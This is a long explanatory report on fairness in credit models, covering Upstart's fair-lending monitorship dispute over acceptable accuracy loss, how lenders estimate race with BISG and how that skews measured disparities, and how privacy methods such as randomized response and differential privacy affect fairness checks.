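The monitor also tested how well each model identified defaulters, ignoring early repayment. Model 2 did as well as the existing model at every level of risk, so most of its 4.8-point loss probably came from predicting early repayment less accurately. Those errors cost investors money but don't leave borrowers with debts they can't pay. Model 4 wrongly flagged fewer people who would repay, but it also missed more people who would default.

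### A test on later loans

A model may be less accurate on later borrowers than on past ones, so the monitor also compared two models on later loans. It trained a baseline and a fairer alternative on about four years of loans made before December 2018. The alternative's error was 8.9 points worse than the baseline's on other loans from the same period, but only 0.4 points worse on loans from the first quarter of 2019. The monitor divided the 2019 loans into five parts, and the alternative beat the baseline in two of them.

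This suggests that a clear loss of accuracy in development can almost disappear in use, but it is only one test on one quarter's data. The monitor had to use a simpler model than Upstart's real one. It had also chosen which inputs to drop using data up to early 2021, which included the later loans used to test the alternative. The monitor said it was unclear which way this affected the result, but it probably helped the alternative, since the baseline was built without those loans.

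### The impasse

Upstart replaced its model before the monitor had finished, so there was no longer any point in recommending Model 2. The monitor instead asked Upstart to apply the same standard to future models, and Upstart refused.

Upstart objected partly on commercial grounds. It argued that a bank might tolerate some loss of accuracy, but that Upstart's own business depended on giving investors the most accurate predictions possible. Hoopes told American Banker that bank regulators had given no sign that they were comfortable with less accurate predictions of default, and recalled the careless lending that preceded the subprime mortgage crisis.

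Upstart's technical objection was that the monitor had made the wrong comparison. When Upstart considers a new model, it trains and tests the old and new models on the same borrowers, calculates the difference in error for each part of the data, and tests whether the average difference could be due to chance. The monitor had estimated a range of uncertainty for one model's error and checked whether the other model's average error fell within it.

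The monitor, Relman Colfax, replied in its fourth and final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), that a difference in accuracy can be real and still too small to matter. An existing model usually scores best on the measure its developers trained it to optimize, so a lender that accepts no loss will rarely, if ever, adopt a fairer one, and its testing would be "window-dressing". The monitor conceded that a court might side with Upstart.

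Upstart accepted almost everything else, including the 0.90 threshold. It developed a search based on adversarial debiasing, but because of the loss in accuracy, it planned to use the search to reduce approval gaps only when the AIR fell below 0.80. It would generally use an older method when the AIR was between 0.80 and 0.90. Upstart said its approach could reduce disparities substantially, but the monitor did not verify this.

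Upstart also proposed a special purpose credit program that would offer lower rates to disadvantaged groups, identified by neighbourhood, at banks that chose to take part. The monitor and the two advocacy groups declined to endorse it or help design it.

### Comparing models on the same borrowers

Upstart was right about the statistics. In the invented scores below, the existing model has a standard error of 10 points and the alternative is 4.8 points worse on average, the same as Model 2.

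| Part of the data | Existing model's error | Alternative's error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 470 | 474 | 4 |
| 2 | 490 | 495 | 5 |
| 3 | 500 | 505 | 5 |
| 4 | 510 | 514 | 4 |
| 5 | 530 | 536 | 6 |
| **Average** | **500** | **504.8** | **4.8** |

The alternative model is worse than the existing one in every part, though the two are comparable by the monitor's standard because 504.8 is well within 10 points of 500. The standard error of the average difference is only about 0.4 points. The existing model's scores vary mainly because some groups of borrowers are harder to predict than others, and those borrowers are just as hard for the alternative, so comparing the models on the same borrowers removes most of that variation.

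The differences could also have been −15, 24, −6, 30 and −9. They still average 4.8, but the standard error of that average is about 9, so nobody could be confident that the alternative was worse. The monitor published only the average for Model 2, so outsiders can't tell which case it resembles.

The monitor's argument that Upstart had already accepted a 10-point range has the same weakness. A commuter whose trip takes between 40 and 60 minutes still loses time by choosing a route that is always five minutes longer. A recession might make any model less accurate, but that is no reason for Upstart to choose one that would do worse in both good years and bad.

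The monitor's margin also depends on the amount of data, which has nothing to do with how much a loss of accuracy costs. A lender that tested its model on four times as many borrowers would halve the standard error, so it could give up only half as much accuracy. A small lender with unreliable measurements could give up far more. If each alternative became the starting point for the next search, five losses of 8 points, each within the margin, would add up to 40. A lender could prevent this by comparing each alternative with a newly trained model that ignores fairness.

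Upstart's test is better at detecting a loss, but it can't show whether the loss matters. With enough borrowers, it would detect a difference of a hundredth of a point. Upstart typically replaces a model only if the new one is at least 1 point better, to justify the cost of switching. By the same standard, it could accept a loss of up to 1 point for a fairer model, though Model 2 would still fail.

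A better standard would combine the two approaches. The lender would decide how much accuracy it could lose, based on profit and defaults, then compare the models on the same borrowers to check whether the loss was within that limit. Medical researchers use a similar method to test whether a cheaper or safer drug works almost as well as an existing one. In the invented example, the alternative would pass with a limit of 6 points and fail with a limit of 3.

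For Model 2, this would mean deciding whether investors should accept a 3.6% drop in expected profit, or possibly a smaller one, in return for more loans to Black applicants. Neither side can decide that with its statistical test. The monitor's best evidence for Model 2 is that it identified defaulters as well as the existing model did, and this doesn't depend on the 10-point margin.

### What other lenders tolerate

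Some lenders set a fixed limit on how much accuracy they will give up. Relman Colfax gave the example of a 5% fall in the KS (Kolmogorov-Smirnov) statistic, which measures how well a model separates people who repay from people who default. KS is the largest difference, across all cut-offs, between the share of repayers a lender approves and the share of defaulters it approves. In the first section's example, the model approved 82% of repayers and 27% of defaulters, a difference of 0.55 at that cut-off.

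A 5% fall in KS can be expensive. Suppose the model's KS is 0.55, a repaid loan earns 1 and a default loses 4. The lender in that example earns 685 from its 2,000 applicants. If KS fell by 5% because the model approved more defaulters, the lender would approve about 14 more of them and lose 8% of its profit. If it fell by 5% because the model refused more repayers, the lender would lose 6%. Both losses are larger than the 3.6% estimated for Upstart's investors under Model 2.

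Lenders that use this limit often take it from their ordinary rules for monitoring models. A lender that keeps using a model until its KS has fallen by 5% evidently doesn't think a smaller fall justifies building a new one. This argument is stronger than the monitor's argument about Upstart, because it is based on losses the lender has knowingly tolerated instead of on chance variation. But a lender may tolerate an ageing model only because replacing it is expensive, which is no reason to choose a less accurate model at the start.

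Many lenders are much stricter. Black and colleagues heard from people at several firms that would give up almost no accuracy for fairness, and a former regulator described several companies that gave up none. A participant who advised lenders described a typical choice between a model with a KS of 0.50 and alternatives with 0.49, 0.48 and 0.40. The first two alternatives would pass under a 5% limit, but some modellers would reject all three. Another participant said modellers had argued over a change in AUC of 0.000001.

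At the other end of the range, a few firms trained thousands of candidate models and chose the fairest of those that performed within 1% or 2% of the best. Most participants said their firms looked for fairer models mainly by dropping one input at a time, though several thought this no longer worked for complex models. One engineer's firm had switched to an adversarial method and found it far more effective.

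Some lenders hardly search for fairer models. One lawyer's bank often skipped statistical tests when a model used only ordinary credit data, because it was confident it could defend such a model as standard practice. Another institution compared each group's predicted default rate with its past default rate, and treated a model as low risk if the predicted rates were no worse than the past ones. A model with a very low AIR could pass this check without the institution ever looking for an alternative.

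### Who decides

The fair lending team usually only advises. Business executives decide whether to use a fairer model, and often how much accuracy it may lose. An engineer told Black and colleagues that an executive may reject a fairer model as too expensive and accept the legal risk of keeping the original model. One participant called the question of how much accuracy to give up "the source of half of my misery in life". Lenders nearly always improvised the limit, after arguments between the staff responsible for a model's performance and the staff responsible for fair lending.

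Many lenders also keep data on race from the people who build their models, so that nobody can accuse them of using it. Some modellers cannot see the results of the fairness tests and learn only that they must change the model, not what is wrong with it, so they may have to try several times. One institution gave its modellers an automatic tool for estimating bias but limited how often they could use it, because with enough attempts they could infer information about applicants' race.

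Black and colleagues do not report how often lenders adopt the fairer models they find, although they planned to ask engineers how many times they had seen this happen. The available accounts suggest that adoption is uncommon. Kareem Saleh, whose company FairPlay AI tests lending models, told American Banker that disagreement over how to judge accuracy and fairness was keeping lenders from using alternatives. A participant in the interviews said many institutions mainly wanted a search that would satisfy a regulator.

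The 35 people interviewed may have described their employers too kindly, and none came from a smaller lender. Most of the pressure they described came from government examiners, who visit regularly, rather than from lawsuits. One lawyer said their institution would not review its models for fairness without the legal risk. The interviews predate the CFPB's 2026 rule on disparate impact. Under that rule, lenders that searched for fairer models mainly to satisfy federal examiners have much less reason to do so outside mortgages.

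## How can racial disparities be measured when lenders do not record race?

Outside mortgages and small-business loans, US lenders and regulators usually have to estimate applicants' race, most often with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). The estimates sort people by race fairly well, but an adverse impact ratio (AIR) calculated from them can be far from the true ratio.

### How BISG works

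The US census publishes the racial make-up of common surnames and of small areas. BISG combines them in three steps:

1. Look up P(race | surname), the share of people with the applicant's surname who belong to each racial group.
2. Find the area around the applicant's address, and calculate P(area | race), the share of each group's national population that lives there.
3. Multiply the two numbers for each group, then scale the results so that they add up to 100%.

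In symbols:

P(race | surname, area) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(area | race)

Suppose a borrower's surname is equally likely to belong to a Black or a white person, and the share of all Black people who live in the borrower's area is three times the share of all white people who do. Multiplying each surname probability by the matching population share gives a ratio of 0.5 × 3 to 0.5 × 1, so the borrower has an estimated 75% chance of being Black and a 25% chance of being white.

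White people may still outnumber Black people in that area. The US had nearly six white adults for every Black adult in 2010, so an area like this would have about two white adults for every Black adult. The estimate is higher than the area's racial make-up suggests because a surname held by equal numbers of Black and white people is held by a much larger share of Black people.

The CFPB's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014) uses the surname Smith as an example. About 22% of Americans named Smith are Black, but only 6% of Black adults live in California, compared with 12% of all adults. The estimated probability that a Smith is Black therefore falls to 17% if they live in California. In practice, estimates use much smaller areas, often a few streets.

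BISG assumes that among people of the same race, surname and area are independent. If Black people called Jones were more likely than other Black people to live in a certain neighbourhood, BISG would underestimate how many of that neighbourhood's Joneses were Black. The census list also covers only surnames with at least 100 holders, which account for about 90% of the population, and the CFPB dropped everyone else.

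### How well it identifies people

The CFPB tested BISG on 190,435 mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012 that recorded race. BISG gave a random Black applicant a higher probability of being Black than a random applicant of another race 95% of the time, compared with 90% for address alone and 87% for surname alone. *Assessing Fair Lending Risks Using Race/Ethnicity Proxies* (Zhang, 2018) also found that BISG predicted mortgage applicants' recorded race better than address or surname alone.

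Good sorting doesn't guarantee a good count. The CFPB's results for Black applicants allow four different totals:

| How to count Black applicants | Total | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Use recorded race | 11,871 | – |
| Add up everyone's probability of being Black | 14,262 | +20% |
| Count everyone with a probability of at least 50% | 9,714 | −18% |
| Count everyone with a probability of at least 80% | 5,210 | −56% |

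Adding up the estimated probabilities overcounts Black applicants, probably because the census describes all adults and Black people are a smaller share of mortgage applicants than of adults. Using thresholds undercounts them because many Black applicants have surnames and addresses more typical of white people. About one in eight Black applicants had an estimated probability of being Black below 10%.

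These errors became a political issue after regulators used BISG in their case against the car lender Ally, which paid $98 million to settle. The American Financial Services Association, a lenders' trade group, commissioned a study of the method, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *AFSA Study Disputes Bureau's Indirect Auto Finance Methodology* (2014). With an 80% threshold, BISG correctly identified under a quarter of Black applicants and inflated their gap in interest payments by 87%, the trade magazine F&I and Showroom reported. In the CFPB's data, BISG correctly identifies 39% of Black applicants at the same threshold. The CFPB said its own analysis used the probabilities directly instead of a threshold.

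### Two ways to measure a gap

An analyst can weight each applicant by their probability of being each race, so that someone with a 75% chance of being Black counts as three-quarters of a Black applicant and a quarter of a white one. Alternatively, the analyst can assign each applicant their most likely race, sometimes leaving out anyone whose probability of being that race is below a threshold.

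*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) shows how each method distorts a measured gap in approvals. In one example, two neighbourhoods have 100 people each. The richer one has 70 people from group A and 30 from group B, and the poorer one has the reverse. The analyst knows only where people live, and so gives each person a 70% chance of belonging to their neighbourhood's majority group.

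In their example, the lender approves everyone in the richer neighbourhood and nobody in the poorer one. Another hypothetical lender approves 80% of group A and 50% of group B, wherever they live. The table shows the gap in approval rates between groups A and B, in percentage points.

| | Approval depends on neighbourhood | Approval depends on race |
|---|---|---|
| True gap | 40 | 30 |
| Weighting by probability | 40 | 4.8 |
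| Assigning the likeliest race | 100 | 12 |

When approval depends on neighbourhood, assigning each person their most likely race more than doubles the measured gap. The 30 people from group B in the richer neighbourhood all get loans, but the analyst counts them as group A. Weighting people by their probability of belonging to each race gives the right answer because neighbours of different races have the same chance of approval.

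When approval depends on race, weighting hides most of the gap. The lender approves 71% of people in one neighbourhood and 59% in the other, and weighting can only average those two rates. The resulting estimates are 67.4% for A and 62.6% for B, which give an AIR of 0.93 when the true AIR is 0.625.

Chen and colleagues give the error from weighting as

measured approval rate − true approval rate = −C / P(group)

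where C is the covariance between belonging to the group and being approved, averaged over people with the same surname and address (here, just the same neighbourhood). For group A, C is 0.7 × 0.3 × (0.8 − 0.5), or 0.063. Dividing by A's half of the population gives 0.126, which is the 12.6 points between 80% and 67.4%.

They then tested both methods on about 17 million mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, with the lender's decision as the outcome. Public mortgage data has no names, so they estimated race from the census tract alone. Weighting understated the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, because in most tracts lenders approved white applicants more often than their Black or Hispanic neighbours. Assigning a race overstated the gaps, and a higher threshold overstated them more. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased the share of unclassified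 applicants from 6.5% to 63%. The applicants still classified as Black or Hispanic lived in the most segregated tracts, where Black and Hispanic approval rates were lower.

The CFPB had expected thresholds to shrink measured gaps, and assigning a race does shrink the gap in the table's second case. The direction of the error depends on why approval rates differ, which is usually what the analyst wants to find out. Coots and colleagues weighted by probability in their audit of a fintech platform, then repeated the analysis using each person's most likely race. The similar results are somewhat reassuring, although both methods can err in the same direction.

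### Errors that follow income

Random errors in borrowers' estimated race make two groups look more alike, and an analyst who knows the error rate can correct for them. Errors related to income can make the gap between groups look larger or smaller than it is.

Suppose a lender approves 70% of applicants in group A and 50% in group B, the groups are equally large, and an analyst assigns 20% of each group to the other. If the errors are random, the measured approval rates are 66% and 54%. The measured gap is 12 percentage points instead of 20, and dividing it by 0.6 gives the true gap.

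Now suppose the misclassified people from B live in rich areas and have a 70% approval rate, while the misclassified people from A live in poor areas and have a 50% approval rate. The number of errors and the groups' true averages are the same as before, but the measured rates are now 74% and 46%, a gap of 28 points. Dividing by 0.6 would raise the gap to 47 points, more than twice its true size.

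Greenwald, Howell and colleagues (2023), in *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?*, found this kind of error in small-business lending. They studied whether lenders approved about 12,000 applicants on the online marketplace Lendio from 2017 to 2019. The applicants had not reported their race, so the researchers used software and manual checks to classify them as Black or not from LinkedIn photographs. They tested this method on pandemic relief loans, for which some borrowers had stated their race. The classifications from photographs had a correlation of 0.87 with the borrowers' own answers, compared with 0.52 for BISG.

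| Measure of race | Black applicants approved | Other applicants approved | AIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BISG | 7.0% | 8.3% | 0.84 |
| Photographs | 6.2% | 8.5% | 0.73 |

A regulator applying the 80% rule would see a warning sign if it used photographs to identify race, but not if it used BISG. BISG tended to misclassify people as Black in poorer areas with larger Black populations, and to miss Black business owners in richer areas. BISG also understated the racial gap more for traditional lenders than for fintechs, so a regulator relying on it could rank lenders in the wrong order.

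The sample includes only people with a matching LinkedIn profile, a small fraction of Lendio's applicants. Photographs also measure how other people see an applicant's race, which matters if a loan officer discriminates by appearance but matters less if a model makes the decision.

### First names, machine learning and regression

Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez (2026), in *Imputing Race*, compared seven methods on 267,212 of the pandemic relief loans. They list Chernenko and Scharfstein's *The Limits of Algorithmic Measures of Race in Studies of Outcome Disparities* (2023) among earlier studies showing that common methods can perform poorly. They measured whether a borrower got the loan from a fintech lender, so their results concern racial gaps in lender type, not in approvals.

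Adding first names to BISG classified Black and white borrowers best. But it overstated the gap between Hispanic and white borrowers by over 40%, and reversed the gap between Black and Hispanic borrowers. A lender that chose the method that most often identified race correctly could therefore mismeasure disparities.

Machine learning models were not reliably better than BISG. One, trained on voter records from three southern states, classified most groups about as well as BISG did. Another, NamePrism, which was designed to recognize nationalities around the world, estimated that 3% of the borrowers were Black when 24% were.

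These tests probably understate how well address-based methods work, because the loan records gave the address of the business instead of the owner's home. Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez also assigned each borrower the most likely race, so their results do not show how BISG would perform if each race were weighted by its probability.

The best method for the gap between Black and white borrowers was BIRDiE, which doesn't assign anyone a race. It uses the probabilities from BISG to estimate each group's outcomes directly. A simpler version is a regression, which finds the approval rates for A and B that best explain the results. For the lender in the earlier example that treats A and B differently, the analyst solves

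0.7a + 0.3b = 71%

0.3a + 0.7b = 59%

and gets a = 80% and b = 50%, the true rates. The method assumes that neighbourhood affects approval only through race. For the lender that approves everyone in the richer neighbourhood and nobody in the poorer one, the same calculation gives approval rates of 175% for A and −75% for B.

An analyst can avoid that problem by estimating race from surnames alone. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer, 2025) did this for Los Angeles mortgage applications from 2023 and adjusted the probabilities for the racial mix at each income level. The typical error in the AIR between Black and white applicants was 2.2 percentage points, compared with 10.6 for ordinary BISG with weighting. The test used partly simulated data, and the researchers work for Stratyfy, which sells software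 to lenders.

Estimates based on surnames alone are less precise because many Black and white Americans share surnames. Surnames can also affect the result through something other than race. BIRDiE was less accurate for gaps involving Asian borrowers, and Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez suggest this is because Asian surnames often indicate a country of origin, and economic outcomes differ greatly between people from different countries.

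### A range instead of one number

An analyst who doesn't trust any of these assumptions can calculate the smallest and largest gaps that the data allow. In the example, the lender approves 80% of A and 50% of B, but the analyst sees only the total approvals in each neighbourhood. The richer neighbourhood has 70 people from A, 30 from B and 71 approvals, so between 1 and 30 of the approvals went to B. In the poorer neighbourhood, between 29 and all 59 of the approvals went to B.

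B received between 30 and 89 of the 130 approvals, so the gap could be anything from 70 points in A's favour to 48 in B's. An analyst therefore can't tell from neighbourhood alone which group the lender favours.

Better information about race narrows the range. If one neighbourhood were 90% A and 10% B, and the other the reverse, the same lender would approve 77 people in the first and 53 in the second. B would have received between 43 and 63 of the 130 approvals, so A's advantage would be between 4 and 44 points, which is still a wide range but excludes zero.

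The range also narrows if the analyst returns to the original neighbourhoods and makes the plausible assumption that B never does better than A within either one. The smallest possible gap is then 4.8 points, the same as the result from weighting. A lender that reports a weighted gap could call it a minimum if that assumption holds. With a real sample of applicants, the analyst would have to widen the range to allow for chance.

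### Asking applicants or matching records

Asking borrowers to report their race avoids the errors of inferring it from names and addresses, but it only covers people who answer. Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez cite evidence that willingness to report race is related to economic outcomes. The timing of the question may matter too. In the first section's example, the lender approved 60% of B and 76% of A, for an AIR of 0.79. Suppose the lender asks about race after the decision, and 60% of B's approved applicants answer but only 40% of B's refused applicants do. B's measured approval rate rises to 69%. If A's response rate doesn't depend on the decision, the AIR rises to 0.91.

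BISG can estimate race for nearly all applicants, including those who would not report it. A lender with self-reports from some applicants can compare them with the BISG estimates for the same people, then check whether applicants who did not answer differ from those who did in estimated race, income or approval rate.

Matching records is another way to get self-reported race. Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez report that researchers have linked credit scores to mortgage applications, and bank accounts to voter files. A bank that issues both mortgages and credit cards already has the recorded race of some of its card customers, though privacy rules may restrict how it uses the data. Voter files cover a wider range of people, but only six states, all southern, record voters' race.

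Matched mortgage customers are not typical borrowers. In 2010, Black people were 12% of US adults but only 6% of mortgage applicants, and Hispanic people were 14% of adults but only 7% of applicants. People who have never applied for a mortgage probably also have less wealth and shorter credit histories, so a gap measured among matched customers may not hold for all card applicants. The matched group is more useful for checking how BISG's errors vary with income and neighbourhood, although that pattern may also differ among people without mortgages.

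### Training a model on estimated race

If a lender measures the racial gap with estimated race, a fairness constraint can leave the true gap in place. In the small-business data, the adverse impact ratio (AIR) was 0.84 when race was estimated with BISG, but 0.73 when it was identified from photographs. A lender that required an AIR of at least 0.80 and relied on BISG would have changed nothing.

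Greenwald and colleagues fitted a mathematical model to that data to examine what happens when the constraint does force a change. The lender in their model would normally approve 9.0% of non-Black applicants and 4.6% of Black applicants. When a regulator requires it to equalize approval rates as measured by BISG, both measured rates become 8.1%. The true rates are then 8.2% for non-Black applicants and 7.2% for Black applicants, so about a quarter of the original gap remains.

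The lender closes the rest of the gap by favouring people with a high estimated probability of being Black. Approving a white applicant with a probability of 80% reduces the measured gap more than approving a Black applicant with a probability of 10%. Among people with the same estimated probability, the gap between Black and non-Black applicants does not change. The model assumes that the lender can see race, or facts such as income and education that carry information about race beyond surname and address. A race-blind lender usually has such facts.

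A fairness constraint based on true race rather than BISG would raise lending to Black borrowers overall, but Greenwald and colleagues estimate that it would also move loans towards richer areas with fewer Black households. Some Black applicants in poorer neighbourhoods could lose loans they would have received under the BISG constraint.

The analysis by Chen and colleagues suggests a partial solution for automated lenders. Weighting is accurate when people whose race is estimated from identical information have the same chance of approval, whatever their race. If a model's decision depends only on income, debts and credit history, a lender can add those inputs to surname and address when it estimates race. Applicants with identical information then get the same decision, so the estimated approval gap has no error if the race probabilities are right.

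To get those probabilities right, the lender needs a sample of similar applicants whose race it knows. The method also can't be applied directly to equal opportunity, because repayment can differ between applicants with identical inputs, as it did between Black and white borrowers on the platform that Coots and colleagues audited.

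## What does privacy protection for race do to fairness and accuracy?

A lender needs some applicants' true race to check its estimates or train a fairer model, but applicants may not want to give that information to the company deciding on their loan. Privacy methods try to let the lender benefit from the information without exposing anyone. They can have three aims:

- hiding an applicant's race from the lender
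- hiding it from anyone who sees the finished model or the results of a fairness check
- protecting the whole loan record, including income, debts and repayments

Encryption can achieve the first aim with almost no loss of accuracy. The other two require adding random noise. Adding it only to the data on race mainly weakens fairness checks and constraints, while adding it to whole records also makes predictions of default less accurate.

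### Encryption and trusted third parties

The simplest way to hide race from a lender is to have someone else hold that data. *Differentially Private Fair Learning* (Jagielski, Kearns and colleagues, 2019) describes two earlier proposals for doing this. In one, a trusted third party holds the data on race and the lender holds the rest. In the other, applicants split the information between several agencies so that no single agency can read it. The lender and the other parties then train a fair model together using secure multiparty computation, a set of cryptographic methods for computing a joint result from data that each party keeps secret.

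Suppose 1 stands for group B and 0 for group A. An applicant from B might split the 1 by sending 738 to one agency and −737 to another. Neither agency can tell the applicant's group from its number alone. Each agency adds up the numbers from all approved applicants, and the sum of the two totals is the number of approved applicants in B.

The lender learns only the result, but the result can reveal an applicant's race. Suppose the agencies report that the lender approved 600 applicants from B. The lender leaves out one approved applicant, repeats the check and gets 599. That applicant must belong to B, even though the encryption worked both times.

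A finished model can leak data in a similar way. Jagielski and colleagues give the example of a support vector machine, a type of model that includes records copied from its training data. If race is one of the inputs, anyone who has the model can read the race of the people in those records. Researchers have also recovered training records from neural networks. *Tensions Between the Proxies of Human Values in AI* (Datta, Nissani and colleagues, 2022) cites research finding that fairness constraints can make a minority group's records easier to expose by giving them more influence over the model.

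### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits how much a result can depend on any one person. Jagielski and colleagues use a version that protects race alone. Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except for one person's race. A training procedure M satisfies the definition if, for every set of possible results O,

P[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ O] + δ

The probabilities come from noise that the procedure adds. The number ε is the privacy budget, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure, often zero. To protect the whole loan record, the inequality must hold for any two datasets that differ in one person's entire record.

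When δ is zero, the result can change the odds that a person belongs to a particular group by at most a factor of e^ε. The table shows this limit for someone who has a 20% chance of belonging to group B based on all the other data.

| Privacy budget (ε) | Largest change in the odds | Highest possible chance after seeing the result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 22% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 40% |
| 2 | 7.4 times | 65% |
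| 4.5 | 90 times | 96% |

Privacy budgets add up when models are trained on the same data. If a lender trains a new model every month on the same borrowers' data with an ε of 1, the simplest guarantee for the year has an ε of 12, which would allow the odds to change by a factor of more than 160,000. More careful accounting gives a smaller total, but repeated use of the data still weakens the protection.

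Differential privacy does not stop a lender from inferring race from proxies. A differentially private analysis could reveal that 90% of the people in a postcode are Black, and the lender could use that to guess the race of everyone who lives there, including people who refused to state it. Differential privacy limits only what the lender could learn from one person's own answer. It therefore adds very little protection when a lender estimates race with BISG, since the lender already has the surnames and addresses.

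### Randomized response

Randomized response protects an applicant's race before the lender receives it. With two groups, the applicant's phone sends the true group with probability e^ε / (e^ε + 1) and otherwise sends the other group. At an ε of 1, it sends the true group 73% of the time. The phone should randomize only once for each person, because someone who saw 20 separate answers could usually identify the true group from the majority.

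The lender in the first section approved 76% of group A and 60% of group B. If its 1,000 applicants in each group used this method, 27% of the people recorded as A would really belong to B, and 27% of those recorded as B would really belong to A. The lender would measure approval rates of 71.7% for A and 64.3% for B. The measured gap would be 7.4 points instead of 16, and the measured adverse impact ratio (AIR) would be 0.90 instead of 0.79. A lender that ignored the noise would therefore see no warning sign under the 80% rule.

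The correction is easy because the lender knows the exact error rate and the errors, unlike BISG's, are unrelated to income or address. Dividing the measured gap by 0.46 (0.73 minus 0.27) gives the true gap on average. But the division also raises the standard error of the gap from 2.1 points to 4.5, so the lender would need nearly five times as many applicants to measure the gap as precisely as before.

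Privacy protection reduces precision more when a group is small. Suppose only 200 of the 2,000 applicants belong to B. At the same ε, just 23% of the people recorded as B really belong to it, and the measured gap falls to 3.1 points. To estimate the true gap, the lender has to divide the measured gap by 0.19 instead of 0.46, and the standard error rises from 3.6 points to 11. The lender could not reliably tell a 16-point gap from no gap. More categories also make the answers noisier. With six racial groups and an ε of 1, the phone would send the applicant's true group only 35% of the time.

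### LinkedIn's system

LinkedIn combines encryption with randomized response to check whether its AI systems treat racial groups differently. Osoba, He and colleagues (2026), in *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints*, describe how two teams at the company do this without showing each other their data. One team has estimates of members' race. The other has the results of the AI system under test. A lender could use the same steps to compare approval rates:

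1. The first team estimates the probability that each person belongs to each racial group, encrypts the estimates and deletes the originals.
2. Both teams encrypt people's identity numbers, then each encrypts the other's version again. The order of encryption doesn't affect the result, so the first team can match the two tables without reading the numbers. It then deletes them.
3. The second team encrypts its outcomes, such as 1 for approved and 0 for refused, in a form that allows some arithmetic without decryption. The first team multiplies each encrypted outcome by the person's race probabilities and adds up the results.
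4. The second team decrypts the totals and calculates an average for each group.

The first team also hides the totals. If a group had 60 weighted applicants and 43 weighted approvals, the team might multiply both numbers by 17. The second team would then see 1,020 and 731, and dividing the second number by the first would still give the correct approval rate of 72%.

LinkedIn estimates race with BISG and adds survey answers from the roughly 6% of its US members who have reported their race. It randomizes those answers with an ε of 4.5, which changes about 5% of them.

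An ε of 4.5 is weak protection by itself because it allows the odds to change 90-fold. Osoba and colleagues argue that it is enough when combined with the encryption, the deletion of personal data and a minimum group size for each check.

LinkedIn tested a system that ranks members and another that recommends items to them, and found no statistically significant racial disparity in either. But the test is lenient, because LinkedIn counts a disparity only when the groups' confidence intervals don't overlap. Approval rates of 76% and 71%, each with a margin of error of 3 points, would pass, even though the 5-point difference is statistically significant, with a margin of error of about 4 points.

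The encryption barely reduced accuracy. On artificial data with known answers, the results were correct to within 0.0003. BISG introduces larger errors. LinkedIn weights people by their race probabilities, a method that Chen, Kallus and colleagues showed can hide most of a gap, and LinkedIn's confidence intervals don't account for BISG's errors. The system was also expensive to build, and testing it cost at least ten times as much as testing a comparable single-party system.

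### Two private ways to train a fair model

Jagielski and colleagues designed two algorithms that use true race to aim for equalized odds while protecting each person's race with differential privacy.

The first algorithm is a private version of the adjustment that Hardt and colleagues apply to finished decisions. The lender trains an ordinary race-blind model, and whoever holds the data on race counts the people in each combination of group, decision and outcome, such as people in group B who were approved and then defaulted. The algorithm adds random noise to each count, then uses the noisy counts to calculate how often to change each group's decisions.

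Changing one person's race lowers one count by one and raises another by one, so the noise has to hide a total change of two people. Its average size is 2/ε people per count. In the first section's example, the lender approved 60 of A's 200 defaulters. At an ε of 1, the noise would typically change the 60 by about two people, or 1 percentage point of the approval rate. At an ε of 0.1, the change would be about 20 people, or 10 points.

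The theoretical guarantee is much looser. With 2,000 records and an ε of 1, it ensures with 95% confidence that the gap among defaulters exceeds the lender's chosen limit by no more than 23 points. With 20,000 records in the same proportions, that margin falls to 2 points. With 2,000 records and an ε of 0.1, there is no guarantee, because A has too few defaulters.

This algorithm needs each applicant's race at decision time, so a US lender could not use it. The second algorithm avoids this by adding privacy to the reductions method of Agarwal and colleagues. In each round, it measures the gaps between groups, adds noise to them and raises the cost of the decisions that cause them. It then chooses a new model partly at random, with the probability of each model proportional to

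exp(−ε′ × loss / 2Δ)

where ε′ is the privacy budget for that choice and Δ is the most that one person's race can change the loss. Models with a lower loss are more likely to win, but nobody can work backwards from the winner to one person's race.

Without privacy, running more rounds brings the result closer to the best fair model. With privacy, each round uses part of the budget, so more rounds mean more noise in each. The lender also has to set B, the maximum penalty for a gap. The guarantee has two parts:

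- error is at most 2ν above that of the best fair model
- the gap is at most γ + (1 + 2ν) / B

Here γ is the lender's limit on the gap, and ν measures the harm from noise and from stopping after a finite number of rounds. A higher B reduces how far the gap can exceed γ, but ν grows in proportion to B. Doubling B from 10 to 20 reduces the 1/B part of the extra gap from 10 points to 5 but doubles the possible extra error. Ten times as many records reduce the second algorithm's extra error about threefold, compared with about tenfold for the first.

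Jagielski and colleagues tested both algorithms by predicting which of about 2,000 US communities had high rates of violent crime. Each record described a community, so the test is weak evidence about individual borrowers. The first algorithm gave good results at meaningful levels of privacy. The second did not, though the researchers calculated that it would with about 20,000 records. A large mortgage lender has that much data on race, but a card issuer with a few thousand volunteered answers does not.

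### Why exact fairness is impossible

Cummings, Kimpara and colleagues (2019), in *On the compatibility of privacy and fairness*, studied whether a model could satisfy differential privacy and also have equal error rates across groups. Datta and colleagues report that the paper found exactly equal error rates to be impossible under differential privacy. They also cite a later theorem that extends the conflict to demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds. A differentially private model that always satisfied any of these criteria would have to be trivial, such as one that approves everyone.

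When δ is zero, changing one person's record cannot stop a private procedure from producing a model it could have produced before. The change can make that model less likely by a factor of at most e^ε. Changing all 2,000 of the lender's records, one at a time, therefore still leaves some chance of getting the same model.

Suppose that model approves some repayers and refuses others. In a dataset where all the approved repayers belong to A and all the refused ones belong to B, the model fails equal opportunity completely. The procedure has some chance of producing the same model from that dataset, so it can't guarantee a fair model every time. Only a model that treats all repayers alike would satisfy equal opportunity on every dataset. If the privacy guarantee also covers repayment records, the model has to treat everyone alike, including people who don't repay.

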